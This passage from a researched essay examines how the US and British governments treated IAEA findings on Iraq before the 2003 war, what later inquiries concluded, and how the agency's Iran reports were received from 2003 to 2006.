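Nine days later, on 16 March, Vice President Dick Cheney was less polite. In NBC News' *Interview with Vice-President Dick Cheney* (2003), the presenter, Tim Russert, said that the IAEA had found that Iraq did not have a nuclear programme, which was a stronger claim than ElBaradei had made. Cheney disagreed and said that the CIA did too. "I think Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong," he said, arguing that the IAEA had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam was doing. He contested the finding by attacking the agency's reliability and offered no new evidence about the tubes, the magnets or the uranium.

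Cheney also claimed that Saddam "has, in fact, reconstituted nuclear weapons". Taken literally, this meant that Iraq already had the bomb. The CIA did not believe that, and Cheney contradicted it in the same interview when he said it was "only a matter of time" until Saddam acquired one. When Russert raised the line again on the same programme on 14 September 2003, Cheney agreed that he had misspoken, said he had meant weapons capability, and added that the administration never had any evidence that Iraq had acquired a nuclear weapon. He did not withdraw the claim that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme or the judgement that ElBaradei was wrong. By then American troops had occupied Iraq for five months.

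In the March interview, Russert also asked Cheney what would happen if Saddam gave up everything and asked only to stay in power. Cheney answered that even if the surrender were "complete and total", the United States would have to assume that Saddam would be "right back in business" tomorrow. The only outcome he could imagine accepting was for Saddam to disarm completely and leave the country. Cheney also rejected an extension of 30 or 60 days, which the French president, Jacques Chirac, had just suggested he might accept. A finished IAEA report giving credible assurance that Iraq had no programme would not have met Cheney's condition, because he objected to what Saddam would do after the inspectors left. Cheney disputed the IAEA's finding, but he also overrode it, because his policy did not depend on winning the dispute.

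The agency remained shut out of the search for weapons after the invasion. When David Kay, who led the American search, told Congress in October 2003 that he had found no weapons of mass destruction, Gwozdecky could not comment because the IAEA had not seen the detailed findings. He pointed out in UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog awaiting US report on Iraqi weapons* (2003) that the agency's mandate to inspect Iraq was still in force and that resolution 1441 entitled it to the information.

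### How London handled the findings

The British government needed the inspectors more than Washington did because it wanted the Security Council to authorize the war. Blair had said at Camp David that the UN had to be "the way of dealing with this issue". Later that month his government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, in which it was more careful about nuclear weapons than Bush had been. It judged that Iraq could not build a bomb while sanctions remained effective, and that Iraq would need one to two years if it obtained fissile material and other essential parts from abroad. But the government also included the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and Blair wrote in the foreword that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was continuing his efforts to develop nuclear weapons.

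The Iraq Inquiry, Sir John Chilcot's independent investigation of how the British government had reached its decisions, reported in 2016. It found that intelligence had not established beyond doubt that Iraq's nuclear efforts were continuing, and that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, should have told Blair so. The government stood by its uranium claim after the IAEA exposed the forgeries, saying the claim rested on other intelligence. Lord Butler's official review accepted this in 2004. The government had said only that Iraq *sought* uranium, while the forged papers recorded a sale, so the IAEA's finding weakened the claim but did not disprove it.

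The British government knew what the inspectors were finding. A chapter of the Inquiry's report, *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003*, sets out ElBaradei's points of 7 March at length. They include a point that neither Powell nor Straw took up, that Iraq's industrial capacity had deteriorated sharply as foreign support and skilled staff left. Two weeks earlier, Blix had told Blair by telephone that it would be absurd if 250,000 troops invaded Iraq and found very little. Blair replied that British intelligence was clear that Saddam had reconstituted his weapons programmes, but the inspectors' work was calling that same intelligence into question.

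The findings then became legally important. On 7 March, the day of ElBaradei's report, the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, advised Blair in confidence that the safest legal course was to secure another resolution authorising force. If Britain relied on resolution 1441 alone, Goldsmith wrote, it would need hard evidence that Iraq was not complying, and the views of UNMOVIC and the IAEA would be "highly significant". A week later his office asked Downing Street to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches, and Downing Street replied that this was unequivocally the Prime Minister's view. Blair, who wanted to go to war, had thus made the judgement that Goldsmith had tied to the inspectors' reports, and the Inquiry could not establish what specific grounds he had relied on.

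Whether this overrode the *nuclear* finding is debatable. Straw's case on 7 March rested on chemical and biological weapons, missiles and Iraq's conduct, so a British minister could have accepted all of ElBaradei's report and still voted for war. But neither Straw nor those who wrote the dossier ever told the public that the nuclear part of the case had weakened.

### What the finding did to the second resolution

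At the 7 March meeting, Straw amended a draft resolution that Britain, the United States and Spain had put forward. Under the new text, the country would have failed to take its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March, ten days later, that Iraq was cooperating fully. ElBaradei had promised his assessment "in the near future", and Blix had said verification would take months even if Iraq helped.

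The draft needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. Bulgaria was ready to join the three sponsors, while France, Germany, Russia, China and Syria were against. The sponsors therefore had to win five of the six remaining members, which were Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. DW's *U.N. Security Council No Closer to Agreement* described the undecided members as keeping "their cards close to their chests".

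Chile, Mexico, Angola and Cameroon did not mention the nuclear finding, which suggests that it did not sway them. All four found Iraq's cooperation inadequate, and Cameroon said outright that Iraq had not taken its final opportunity. They hesitated over the remedy. Chile wanted rigorous inspections with a time limit, Mexico thought that the Council could be firmer by peaceful means, and Cameroon wanted a credible alternative to both war and endless inspections. A government could have doubted an ultimatum for these reasons even if it distrusted Iraq about everything.

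The finding probably mattered more by denying the sponsors a nuclear argument, which left them to make their case on Iraq's other weapons. If ElBaradei had reported that Iraq was enriching uranium, the five undecided governments would probably have agreed to act, and France would probably have struggled to defend more inspections. Ana Palacio, Spain's foreign minister, came close to conceding this on 7 March. She allowed that inspectors might get results on nuclear material and missiles without the regime's help, but argued that they could not do so on chemical and biological weapons. Powell spent far more of his speech on bombs for germ and chemical agents than on the nuclear question.

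ElBaradei's report also gave France a respectable reason to oppose military action. De Villepin told the Council that France could not accept an ultimatum "as long as the inspectors are reporting progress", which RFE/RL's *UN* (2003) took as a repeated promise to block any resolution authorising force. ElBaradei's report offered the clearest evidence of progress, and PBS NewsHour's *Blix, ElBaradei Deliver Mixed Report on Iraqi Disarmament* (2003) called it his strongest statement so far on Iraq's cooperation. But France also had other reasons. De Villepin argued that war would increase terrorism and might break Iraq apart, and on 10 March Chirac said that France would vote against the draft whatever the circumstances. The inspectors' reports made France's position easier to hold, but there is little sign that they created it.

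On 17 March the sponsors gave up seeking a vote on the resolution. Most of the immediate political damage was in Britain. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, resigned from the cabinet that day. The next day 139 Labour members of parliament rebelled and backed an amendment stating that the case for war had not been established, "especially given the absence of specific United Nations authorisation". Blair won the vote with Conservative support. In 2004 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, called the war illegal, and the Inquiry later concluded that Britain had undermined the Security Council's authority by acting without a majority. Washington had wanted the resolution partly for Blair's sake and never treated it as a condition for going to war. Cheney had told Russert that if the UN would not disarm Saddam, the United States and its partners would have to. The finding therefore helped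 to make the war more damaging, politically and legally, for the British government, which cared most about UN approval, but it did not delay either Britain or the United States.

### The campaign against ElBaradei

ElBaradei's second term was due to end in 2005, and the United States opposed a third, citing the large donor countries' policy that heads of international organisations should serve no more than two terms. But in December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the administration had intercepted dozens of telephone calls between ElBaradei and Iranian diplomats and was searching them for material to help remove him. Officials who had read the intercepts told the newspaper that they contained no evidence of misconduct. Zunes's *El Baradei and the IAEA's Nobel Peace Prize*, which is hostile to American policy, quotes the Post on the intention to "keep the spotlight on El-Baradei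 and raise the heat".

Washington and ElBaradei also disagreed about Iran. Washington was interested in the calls with Iranians because it thought by then that he was too soft on Tehran. In October 2004, days before the American presidential election, he had also told the Security Council that more than 300 tonnes of high explosives had disappeared in Iraq since the invasion, including HMX that his inspectors had kept under seal. According to Zunes, some governments under IAEA investigation, including Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Brazil, wanted ElBaradei gone because they found him too tough.

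The US campaign to replace ElBaradei failed because no government had nominated a rival by the deadline at the end of 2004. Few other members of the Board wanted him out. He met Powell's successor, Condoleezza Rice, in Washington on 9 June 2005. The United States then dropped its objection, and the Board reappointed him by consensus on 13 June. That October he and the IAEA shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

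## Was it reasonable to doubt the inspectors in Iraq?

When Cheney dismissed ElBaradei's finding in March 2003, he pointed to the IAEA's record in Iraq, and he was right about the years before 1991. The agency was safeguarding research reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, when the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, based in the same complex, set up an office in January 1982 to research uranium enrichment. By early 1991 the programme employed several thousand people, according to *Nuclear*, a chapter of the 2004 report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion. Iraq was bringing electromagnetic separators into service at its Tarmiya plant, running one centrifuge on a test stand and designing a bomb that a missile could carry.

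After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to take some of the reactor fuel that the IAEA was safeguarding and enrich it further for a single weapon. The plan needed a set of 50 centrifuges that Iraq had not built, and the Iraq Survey Group lists other obstacles. But the IAEA did not know about the plan at the time, and Iraq admitted it only in 1995.

Iraq then lied to inspectors about the programme. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023), a political scientist in Oslo who has worked through Iraqi records and the papers of former officials, describes the first months in a lecture. In mid-1991, a team under David Kay photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying away equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Blix, who ran the IAEA at the time, went to Baghdad and offered the Iraqis an excuse, suggesting that perhaps they had misread the resolution and thought they didn't have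 to declare such things. They told him there was no programme, but within days admitted that there was one.

For years afterwards, Iraq admitted little beyond what inspectors could already prove. It played down its centrifuge work until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraq handed over a large collection of documents it had hidden. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* blamed UNSCOM's troubles on "systematic Iraqi denial, duplicity, and deception", which is a fair description of Iraq's conduct in the early 1990s.

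A doubter in 2003 could also point out that inspectors had been away for four years, that Iraq still had many of its scientists, and that finding many empty buildings doesn't prove the next one is empty. Governments that opposed the war also had suspicions. In the Iraq Survey Group's October 2003 *Statement on the Interim Progress Report*, Kay recalled that both inspectors and intelligence agencies had worked from incomplete and often false Iraqi data. On this record, it would have been foolish to take an Iraqi denial at face value in the autumn of 2002.

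### Why 2003 was a different search

The inspectors' failure before 1991 is weaker evidence about 2003 than Cheney made it sound, because they had wider access by then. In the 1980s they mainly checked the material Iraq had declared, at the sites it had declared. After the Gulf War the Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere, and in 2002 it renewed and strengthened that right.

American intelligence had also missed most of the programme. Cheney told NBC News that when he was defence secretary, before the Gulf War, officials had estimated that Iraq was eight to ten years from a nuclear weapon, but that it turned out to have been one or two years away. He offered this as a reason to distrust the IAEA, though it was an equally good reason to distrust the American agencies whose judgement he preferred.

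A revived programme would also have been large. The Iraq Survey Group judged that, to produce material for weapons, Iraq would have had to redevelop and test its methods of making centrifuges, build thousands of them, learn to run them together and produce tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. Iraq had no working plant to supply the uranium. Bombing in 1991 had wrecked the plant at Al-Qaim that extracted uranium from phosphate ore, and the IAEA had sealed the mine that fed a smaller plant. This work would have required buildings, specialists and foreign suppliers, and inspectors were examining all three.

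The doubters' best technical point, in the same passage, is that the first stage of research might need only a single centrifuge, which fits in a workshop. Inspectors could therefore be much more confident that Iraq had no enrichment plant than that no Iraqi engineer was experimenting with a centrifuge.

Foreign governments could have settled the matter by sharing their secret intelligence with the inspectors, who could enter any building to check it. The IAEA repeatedly asked these governments for "actionable information". They provided more towards the end of the inspections, but its "nature and extent" remained limited. The intelligence they did supply did not confirm their suspicions: the eight suspected nuclear sites showed no nuclear activity, the papers in the scientist's house concerned old laser research, and the Niger documents were forgeries.

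Someone who still believed the programme existed could explain such a run of failures in two ways. Iraq might have moved everything before the inspectors came, or governments might have withheld their best tips to protect their sources. The first explanation is plausible for a box of papers but much less so for a plant. The second may have been true, but a government that withholds its evidence has little reason to complain when others don't act on it.

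### What an empty search is worth

The sceptics' slogan, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is wrong as it stands. An empty search is evidence of absence, and its strength depends on how good the search was. Let *p* be the probability, before inspections, that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme. Let *d* be the probability that inspectors would have found the programme if it existed. If they find nothing, the probability that it exists becomes

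p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose that *p* is 0.70 and *d* is 0.5. Of 100 countries that look like Iraq, 70 would have a programme, and inspectors would find half of those, leaving 35 undetected. The other 30 would have no programme. Inspectors would therefore find nothing in 65 countries, and 35 of those, or 54%, would be hiding a programme.

| Belief before the search (*p*) | Chance of detection (*d*) | Belief after finding nothing |
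|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

These numbers are only illustrations, as neither side published any. The underlying disagreement was about *p*, although the public argument was largely about *d*. Cheney thought that the IAEA would miss a programme, and ElBaradei described methods that would have caught one. But a poor search cannot make anyone more suspicious. If *d* is zero, the formula returns *p*, and any higher value of *d* gives a lower result. So anyone who was certain of a programme in March 2003 and relied on the inspectors' weakness must already have been certain in November 2002.

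Better inspections would not necessarily have narrowed their disagreement either. If two people agree that *d* is 0.9 but start at 0.70 and 0.95, the gap between them grows from 25 percentage points to 47, and one now thinks a programme unlikely while the other still thinks it probable.

The inspectors' other work should have narrowed the disagreement. The formula treats *p* as fixed, but the IAEA also tested the evidence behind a high *p*. Suppose the aluminium tubes and the uranium story had raised an official's *p* from 0.70 to 0.95. Once the IAEA had shown that the tubes were probably for rockets and the Niger papers were fake, the official should have gone most of the way back to 0.70 before allowing for the empty search. The final figure would then be closer to 0.19 than to 0.66. An official could avoid this revision only by having other evidence or by relying on Saddam's history alone.

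A single value of *d* also hides the fact that an enrichment plant is easier to detect than small-scale research. If 35 of the 70 countries with programmes have a plant, which inspectors detect nine times in ten, and the other 35 have only small-scale research, which they detect one time in five, then after an empty search the chance of a plant is about 6%, of small-scale research about 46%, and of no programme just under half. A careful doubter could thus accept everything ElBaradei reported and still suspect that Iraq had a programme, though mostly one that had not yet built a plant.

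### What the doubt could justify

Cheney's argument does not depend on a high probability that Iraq would get a nuclear weapon. In a speech in July 2003, reported by The Washington Times (2003), he quoted the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, in which six agencies agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme and could make a weapon "in months to a year" once it had enough weapons-grade material. He said that dismissing such a warning "would have been irresponsible in the extreme". It would indeed be unreasonable to ignore a 19% chance of a nuclear-armed Saddam just because it is less than half.

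But getting the weapons-grade material was the hard part, and the inspectors were good at detecting attempts to make it at home, though they could have missed smuggled material. More important, Washington had an option besides war or inaction in March 2003, because the IAEA was asking for two to three more months. The high stakes were a reason to want the information that the extra time could provide. On the illustrative figures, if it had raised *d* from 0.5 to 0.9, another empty result would have cut the probability of a programme from 0.54 to 0.19. If there had been a programme, inspectors would probably have found it, and Washington would have had its case for the Security Council.

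ElBaradei had allowed that outside pressure was possibly behind Iraq's better cooperation, and governments could not keep an invasion force in the desert indefinitely. The difficulty of sustaining that pressure is a serious objection to open-ended inspections, but less so to a three-month delay. Some advocates of war had a different objection. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that even monitoring that successfully controlled Iraq's weapons "would nevertheless leave Saddam in power". No report from the IAEA could have answered this objection, or Cheney's.

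### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group had no obvious reason to vindicate ElBaradei. The US defence secretary and the director of central intelligence commissioned it, according to a CIA review. It worked from May 2003 to September 2004, first under Kay and then under Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM. It could question captured officials and read their files without the old regime watching.

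The Iraq Survey Group's main nuclear finding was that Saddam had ended the programme in 1991 and that there was no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. The group judged that centrifuge development had essentially stopped that year and that Iraq had not continued with any other method of enrichment. Iraq had not rebuilt its ability to convert uranium or taken steps to advance its bomb design, and its capacity to restart the programme had "progressively decayed". Jamal Ja'far, who had designed Iraq's magnetic centrifuge before the Gulf War, did not think the country could have revived such a complicated effort in the conditions of 2002.

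The searchers found one offer of uranium from abroad after 1991, and Iraq had turned it down. A Ugandan businessman had approached the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi with uranium said to come from the Congo. In May 2001 the embassy reported to Baghdad that it had told him Iraq did not deal in such materials and had explained the sanctions. This is better evidence than anything Iraq said to inspectors, because it was internal correspondence that Americans found in the intelligence service's headquarters.

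The Iraq Survey Group did find things the IAEA had missed. The former head of the centrifuge programme had kept banned documents and components, apparently against the regime's orders. An engineer from the electromagnetic programme claimed that the head of Iraq's military industries had told him in 1997 to continue related laboratory work to preserve the technology. Both men said they had official approval, although it appeared to the Group that they had acted on their own. These finds would have helped a future programme but did not amount to one, so they fit a low *d* for small things.

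Doubters had better evidence for their suspicions about what Saddam wanted. Several senior Iraqis told the searchers that they assumed he would restart the nuclear programme once sanctions ended. He had raised nuclear scientists' pay in the late 1990s and stopped them from leaving their jobs or the country. The searchers concluded, in a summary that the Iraq Inquiry reproduced, that he wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons afterwards. It was therefore reasonable for Cheney to fear that Saddam would restart the nuclear programme once international scrutiny eased, but his claim that Saddam had already done so was false.

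The absence of a programme does not by itself show that the doubters were unreasonable, because a reasonable estimate can turn out wrong. It does not refute someone who put the chance of a programme at 19% in March 2003, or someone who put it at 54%. It counts against Cheney and Blair because they had claimed to know that one existed.

### Why Iraq looked guilty

Iraq's behaviour needs explaining if it had no programme. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that each new admission made the lifting of sanctions less likely, while continued denial also kept them in place. Iraq's leaders had put themselves in this position in the spring of 1991, when Hussein Kamel decided to disclose only what he thought outsiders already knew. Their weapons scientists had advised them to declare everything, since inspectors would have free access and nobody could hide programmes with thousands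 of employees.

After Kay's team exposed the nuclear programme, Iraq still had thousands of undeclared chemical weapons and some biological ones. According to Braut-Hegghammer, it destroyed them in secret because officials feared that admitting to them would bring an attack. Iraq then could not prove that it had disarmed, so Blix could not confirm in 2003 that the anthrax was gone.

The same fear shaped later confessions. By early 1995 inspectors had strong evidence of the biological programme. Tariq Aziz, a senior minister, wanted to admit it and close the matter. Kamel replied that because Iraq had hidden the biological work inside its chemical declarations, an admission would reopen every other file and sanctions would last for ever. As a compromise, they admitted that Iraq had produced biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons, which nobody was likely to believe.

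From about that time Saddam's government did try to cooperate, but it had trouble getting its people to obey. Ministers spent hours pleading with officials to give inspectors what they asked for. Some staff hid centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. Even senior officials did not believe Saddam when he told them that Iraq had no banned weapons. In 2002 officials ordered their staff never to mention nerve gas in any communication, so that nobody could cite the words as a violation. Powell played an intercepted order of this kind to the Security Council as evidence of concealment.

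Braut-Hegghammer finds it hard to see what else Iraqi officials could have done by 2003. This perhaps gives them too much credit, since in their new declaration they also cut historical information that earlier ones had contained. *Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more weight on Washington, arguing that the chief obstacle was convincing Baghdad that sanctions could ever end. The two explanations are compatible, because Iraq had little to gain from another confession after Madeleine Albright, then the US secretary of state, indicated in 1997 that sanctions would stay whatever Iraq did.

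Outsiders had settled on a simpler explanation for Iraq's obstruction. In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was "almost certainly" obstructing inspectors more to preserve future options than for fear of revealing past misdeeds. Braut-Hegghammer calls this judgment sensible at the time, only months after the convoy, but finds that nobody seriously revisited it. As early as 1992, UN inspectors were privately telling Washington and London that Iraq no longer threatened the region with such weapons, and that Baghdad might be behaving as it did to avoid looking weak to Iran.

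The CIA came to a similar view in *Misreading Intentions*, a secret review of January 2006 that the National Security Archive has published. Passages quoted by Time describe "clumsy but genuine" Iraqi moves towards openness that had "seemed to confirm" that Iraq was hiding evidence. The clearest example is the documents Iraq surrendered after Kamel's defection, which sceptics on the Security Council took as proof that Iraq had always been hiding something and still was.

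In terms of the formula, these analysts let no evidence lower *p*. If Iraq refused to hand over a document, they concluded that it was hiding a programme. If it produced one, they concluded that it had been hiding a programme and was probably hiding more. Either reading may be right in a given case. But if both obstruction and openness raise the probability of guilt, an innocent country cannot lower it, and inspections can only confirm what the analyst already thinks.

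### Four inquiries

Official investigators in Washington and London later criticised this habit of mind, though they differed on who was responsible. In its July 2004 report, the US Senate's intelligence committee examined the agencies but not the politicians who used their work. It found that most of the main judgements in the October 2002 estimate either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. Analysts had been so sure that Iraq had active programmes that they failed to test the assumption. The committee also faulted the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency for not examining the Niger documents carefully enough to notice obvious problems that the IAEA had found within weeks.

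A presidential commission led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found that analysts had in effect shifted the burden of proof, requiring evidence that Iraq had no weapons programmes instead of evidence that it did. They accepted information that fitted their theory and discounted information that contradicted it. The commission blamed the CIA for not telling policymakers how uncertain its intelligence was, but had no authority to investigate how they used that intelligence. Neither American inquiry, then, could say whether Bush and Cheney had given the inspectors' findings proper weight.

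Lord Butler's review in London, also published in July 2004, dealt with that question more directly. According to a commentary from the Acronym Institute, Butler was "surprised" that nobody in government reassessed the quality of the intelligence once inspectors were finding nothing. He also found no recent intelligence suggesting that Iraq was a more immediate concern than other countries. The criticism applies to ministers as well as analysts, since either could have asked for a reassessment. Blair's government had backed the return of inspectors but did not use their results to check its own beliefs.

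Sir John Chilcot was one of the five members of that review (Butler, 2004, *Opening Statement by the Chairman*), and his own inquiry went further twelve years later. It described an ingrained belief in Whitehall that Iraq had kept some of its weapons capability and could conceal its activities from inspectors. The inquiry found that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee nor policymakers had at any stage examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or programmes. Officials could have examined it without trusting Saddam, or even ElBaradei, by listing the intelligence reports they relied on, marking the ones inspectors had been able to check, and counting how many had held up.

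## How were the Iran reports received from 2003 to 2015?

On 17 March 2003, the day the IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iraq, ElBaradei told the Board of Governors about his visit to Iran the month before. An Iranian exile group had announced in August 2002 that the country was building secret nuclear sites, one near Natanz in central Iran. According to his *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* (2003), he saw a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz that was nearly ready to run and a much larger one under construction.

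Building the plants in secret was not clearly a breach of Iran's safeguards agreement. The rules at the time required Iran to describe a new plant to the IAEA at least 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, and Iran agreed during ElBaradei's visit to give much earlier notice. Iran did breach the agreement by not reporting uranium that its scientists had already used, and inspectors spent the rest of 2003 uncovering these breaches.

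### "Simply impossible to believe"

Iranian officials repeatedly changed their account when inspectors contradicted it. In February 2003 they said a Tehran workshop, the Kalaye Electric Company, had made centrifuge parts but had never tested them with nuclear material. They blamed leaking valves for the loss of 1.9 kg of imported uranium hexafluoride. In August inspectors took samples at the workshop and found particles of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched, that did not match Iran's declared stock. In October Iran admitted it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges there.

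ElBaradei set out the results on 10 November in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years and laser enrichment for 12. It had made small amounts of low enriched uranium by both methods and separated a little plutonium. Most of the breaches involved limited quantities of nuclear material, but they concerned the most sensitive parts of the fuel cycle, and Iran had continued its policy of concealment until the previous month.

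Near the end, ElBaradei wrote that there was to date "no evidence" that the undeclared material and activities were related to a nuclear weapons programme. In the next sentence he warned that, because of Iran's past concealment, the IAEA would need some time to conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful.

John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, replied two days later in a speech at a Washington dinner, *The Continuing Threat of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003). He called the "no evidence" statement "simply impossible to believe" and argued that such a large, covert effort to enrich uranium and separate plutonium made sense only as part of a weapons programme. He also quoted Thomas Cochran, a scientist at an American environmental group, who asked what would count as evidence if 18 years of secret work did not. Bolton didn't mention ElBaradei's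 warning about how long a peaceful conclusion would take. Another American statement, collected by the Acronym Institute, included the warning and called the report "very strong".

Part of this dispute was about the meaning of "evidence." If it means anything that makes a conclusion more likely, Cochran was right, because a government that wants a bomb is more likely to hide enrichment for 18 years than one that wants electricity. ElBaradei, a lawyer, seems to have meant something that tied the material to a weapon, and "no proof" would have been a safer phrase. But Bolton ruled out every other explanation, which Cochran's point did not justify.

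Iran's president, Mohammad Khatami, said Iran had hidden its work because the United States was trying to stop it and impose sanctions, according to Dawn's *Iran has complaints over IAEA report* (2003). This might explain secret purchases abroad, but it is a poor excuse for lying to inspectors about old laboratory experiments. Khatami complained about ElBaradei's list of violations but welcomed the sentence Bolton had attacked. Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. agency draws fire on Iran report* quotes him as saying, "This proves our claim." The IAEA had made no such finding, and its spokesman told AFP, in a report carried by Dawn, that the agency stood by what it had written.

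### The same breaches, two years later

The Board did not find Iran non-compliant in 2003. On 26 November it deplored Iran's concealment but chose to continue with inspections and diplomacy. ElBaradei called it a good day for peace (Iran Watch, *Outcome of the Board of Governors' Consideration of the Implementation of Safeguards*, 2003). Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and were trying to negotiate a permanent end to it. The United States wanted a referral to the Security Council throughout, but the Europeans withheld their support while the talks continued.

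The talks broke down in August 2005, when Iran restarted the plant that converts uranium ore into feedstock for centrifuges. The three European governments then joined the American push. On 24 September the Board voted that Iran's "many failures and breaches" constituted non-compliance, and it cited ElBaradei's report of November 2003 for the details. Its members had taken 22 months to draw a legal conclusion from facts they already had. The restart prompted the vote, although it broke no safeguards obligation. The Board's own resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), described Iran's suspension as voluntary and not legally binding.

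The Board also found that the lack of confidence that Iran's purposes were peaceful raised questions for the Security Council, but it put off deciding when to report to the Council. It said it was "uncertain of Iran's motives", so it had not found that Iran was building a bomb.

The IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) records 22 votes in favour, one against and 12 abstentions. Venezuela voted against, while Russia, China, Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, Algeria, Nigeria, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Tunisia, Vietnam and Yemen abstained. The Board usually settled such matters by consensus, so holding a vote was itself a sign of disagreement. Russia objected to "ambiguous assessments and controversial schemes" in its *Press Release Regarding Adoption by IAEA Board of Governors of Resolution* (2005) and said the IAEA could settle the matter itself. According to the Arms Control Association's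 *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*, China also opposed a referral on those grounds.

India voted for the resolution but disagreed with its finding of non-compliance. The Indian Embassy's *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution on the Iran Nuclear Issue* (2005) pointed out that the draft acknowledged "good progress" by Iran in correcting its breaches, and said that the finding was therefore "not justified". This was a weak legal argument, because correcting a breach does not erase it, but it makes India's vote harder to read as agreement with the finding. India said it had voted yes because the draft allowed more time for diplomacy. It was also negotiating a nuclear energy agreement with Washington, and in January 2006 the American ambassador in Delhi warned that the agreement would fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran again.

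Iran resumed enrichment research that month. On 4 February the Board voted to report it to the Security Council, by 27 to three with five abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2006). Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. Russia, China, Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen, which had previously abstained, voted yes. The Japan Times reported that Russia and China had agreed only on condition that the Council take no action until at least March. Egypt, new to the Board, held up the vote until the sponsors accepted a clause on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which was widely understood to be about Israel.

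South Africa abstained again, along with Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia and Libya. Its governor, Abdul Minty, gave the fullest reasons in *IAEA meeting on implementation of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons safeguards agreement* (2006). He argued that the Board could not refer Iran until the inspectors had completed a definitive assessment, on which they might make progress by the March meeting, and that an early referral would make the IAEA subservient to the Security Council. The first point is doubtful, because the Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance, which it had already found. Minty had a stronger case when he told members not to treat voluntary measures as legal obligations. DW reported that Iran's delegate, Javad Vaidi, went further and told reporters that the resolution had no "legal or technical grounds", but it did have legal grounds, although its timing was political.

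President Bush welcomed the referral and, in his *Statement on the International Atomic Energy Agency Board of Governors Vote* (2006), quoted the Board on Iran's "many failures and breaches". The Board had taken its account of those breaches from the report whose conclusion Bolton had found impossible to believe.

Iran retaliated by ending its voluntary application of the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to workshops where it was developing more advanced centrifuges. In September ElBaradei told IAEA members that the agency could make no further progress in assuring them that Iran had no undeclared activities. In the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Limits Leave Iran Intel Gaps*, Wayne White, a former State Department intelligence analyst, said the loss of access could lead analysts to underestimate what Iran could do, as they had with Iraq before 1991, or could let unsupported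 stories about secret sites go unchallenged.

### A caption and an inspector

In August 2006 the Republican staff of the US House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence published an error that was unusually easy for the IAEA to correct. *Recognizing Iran as a Strategic Threat* (2006) captioned a satellite photograph of Natanz with the claim that Iran was "currently enriching uranium to weapons grade" there. Weapons grade is about 90%, but inspectors had found uranium enriched to only 3.5%, according to UPI's *U.N. inspectors refute U.S. Iran data* (2006). The staff had given the correct figure for weapons grade two pages earlier. They had also written that American intelligence agencies thought Iran probably did not yet have the material for a bomb.

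They also wrote that ElBaradei had removed Chris Charlier, the IAEA's senior inspector for Iran, for allegedly raising concerns about Iranian deception and concluding that Iran wanted weapons. They suggested he might have broken an "unstated IAEA policy" against "telling the whole truth". In fact, Iran had refused to accept Charlier as an inspector, as any state with a safeguards agreement may do. He was still analysing Iran's programme in Vienna.

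Vilmos Cserveny, the IAEA's director for external relations, protested in a 12 September letter to the committee's chairman, Peter Hoekstra. He corrected the caption and called the suggestion of a secret policy "outrageous and dishonest". CBS News quoted the full sentence, but UPI reported that inspectors had used those words about the whole committee report. The committee's Democratic staff had not endorsed the report, whose main author, Frederick Fleitz, had earlier worked for Bolton at the State Department. *US Report on Iran Dishonest* (Heinrich, 2006) noted that the letter recalled the IAEA's clashes with the Bush administration before the Iraq war.

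The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that had documented Iran's violations at length and had no reason to protect Tehran, checked the report independently. In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Shire and Albright (2006) called on the committee to correct or withdraw it. They agreed with the IAEA about the caption and Charlier. They also objected to a claim that spent fuel from the Bushehr power station could yield weapons-grade plutonium for 30 bombs a year, since plutonium from a power reactor in normal use is far from ideal for weapons.

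Shire and Albright's most important complaint was that the staff never told readers that the IAEA had not concluded that Iran had a weapons programme. The staff had quoted ElBaradei's November 2003 report on Iran's concealment, but not the "no evidence" sentence two paragraphs later. The committee defended the caption by pointing to the accurate statements elsewhere, and Shire and Albright replied that captions are what people notice.

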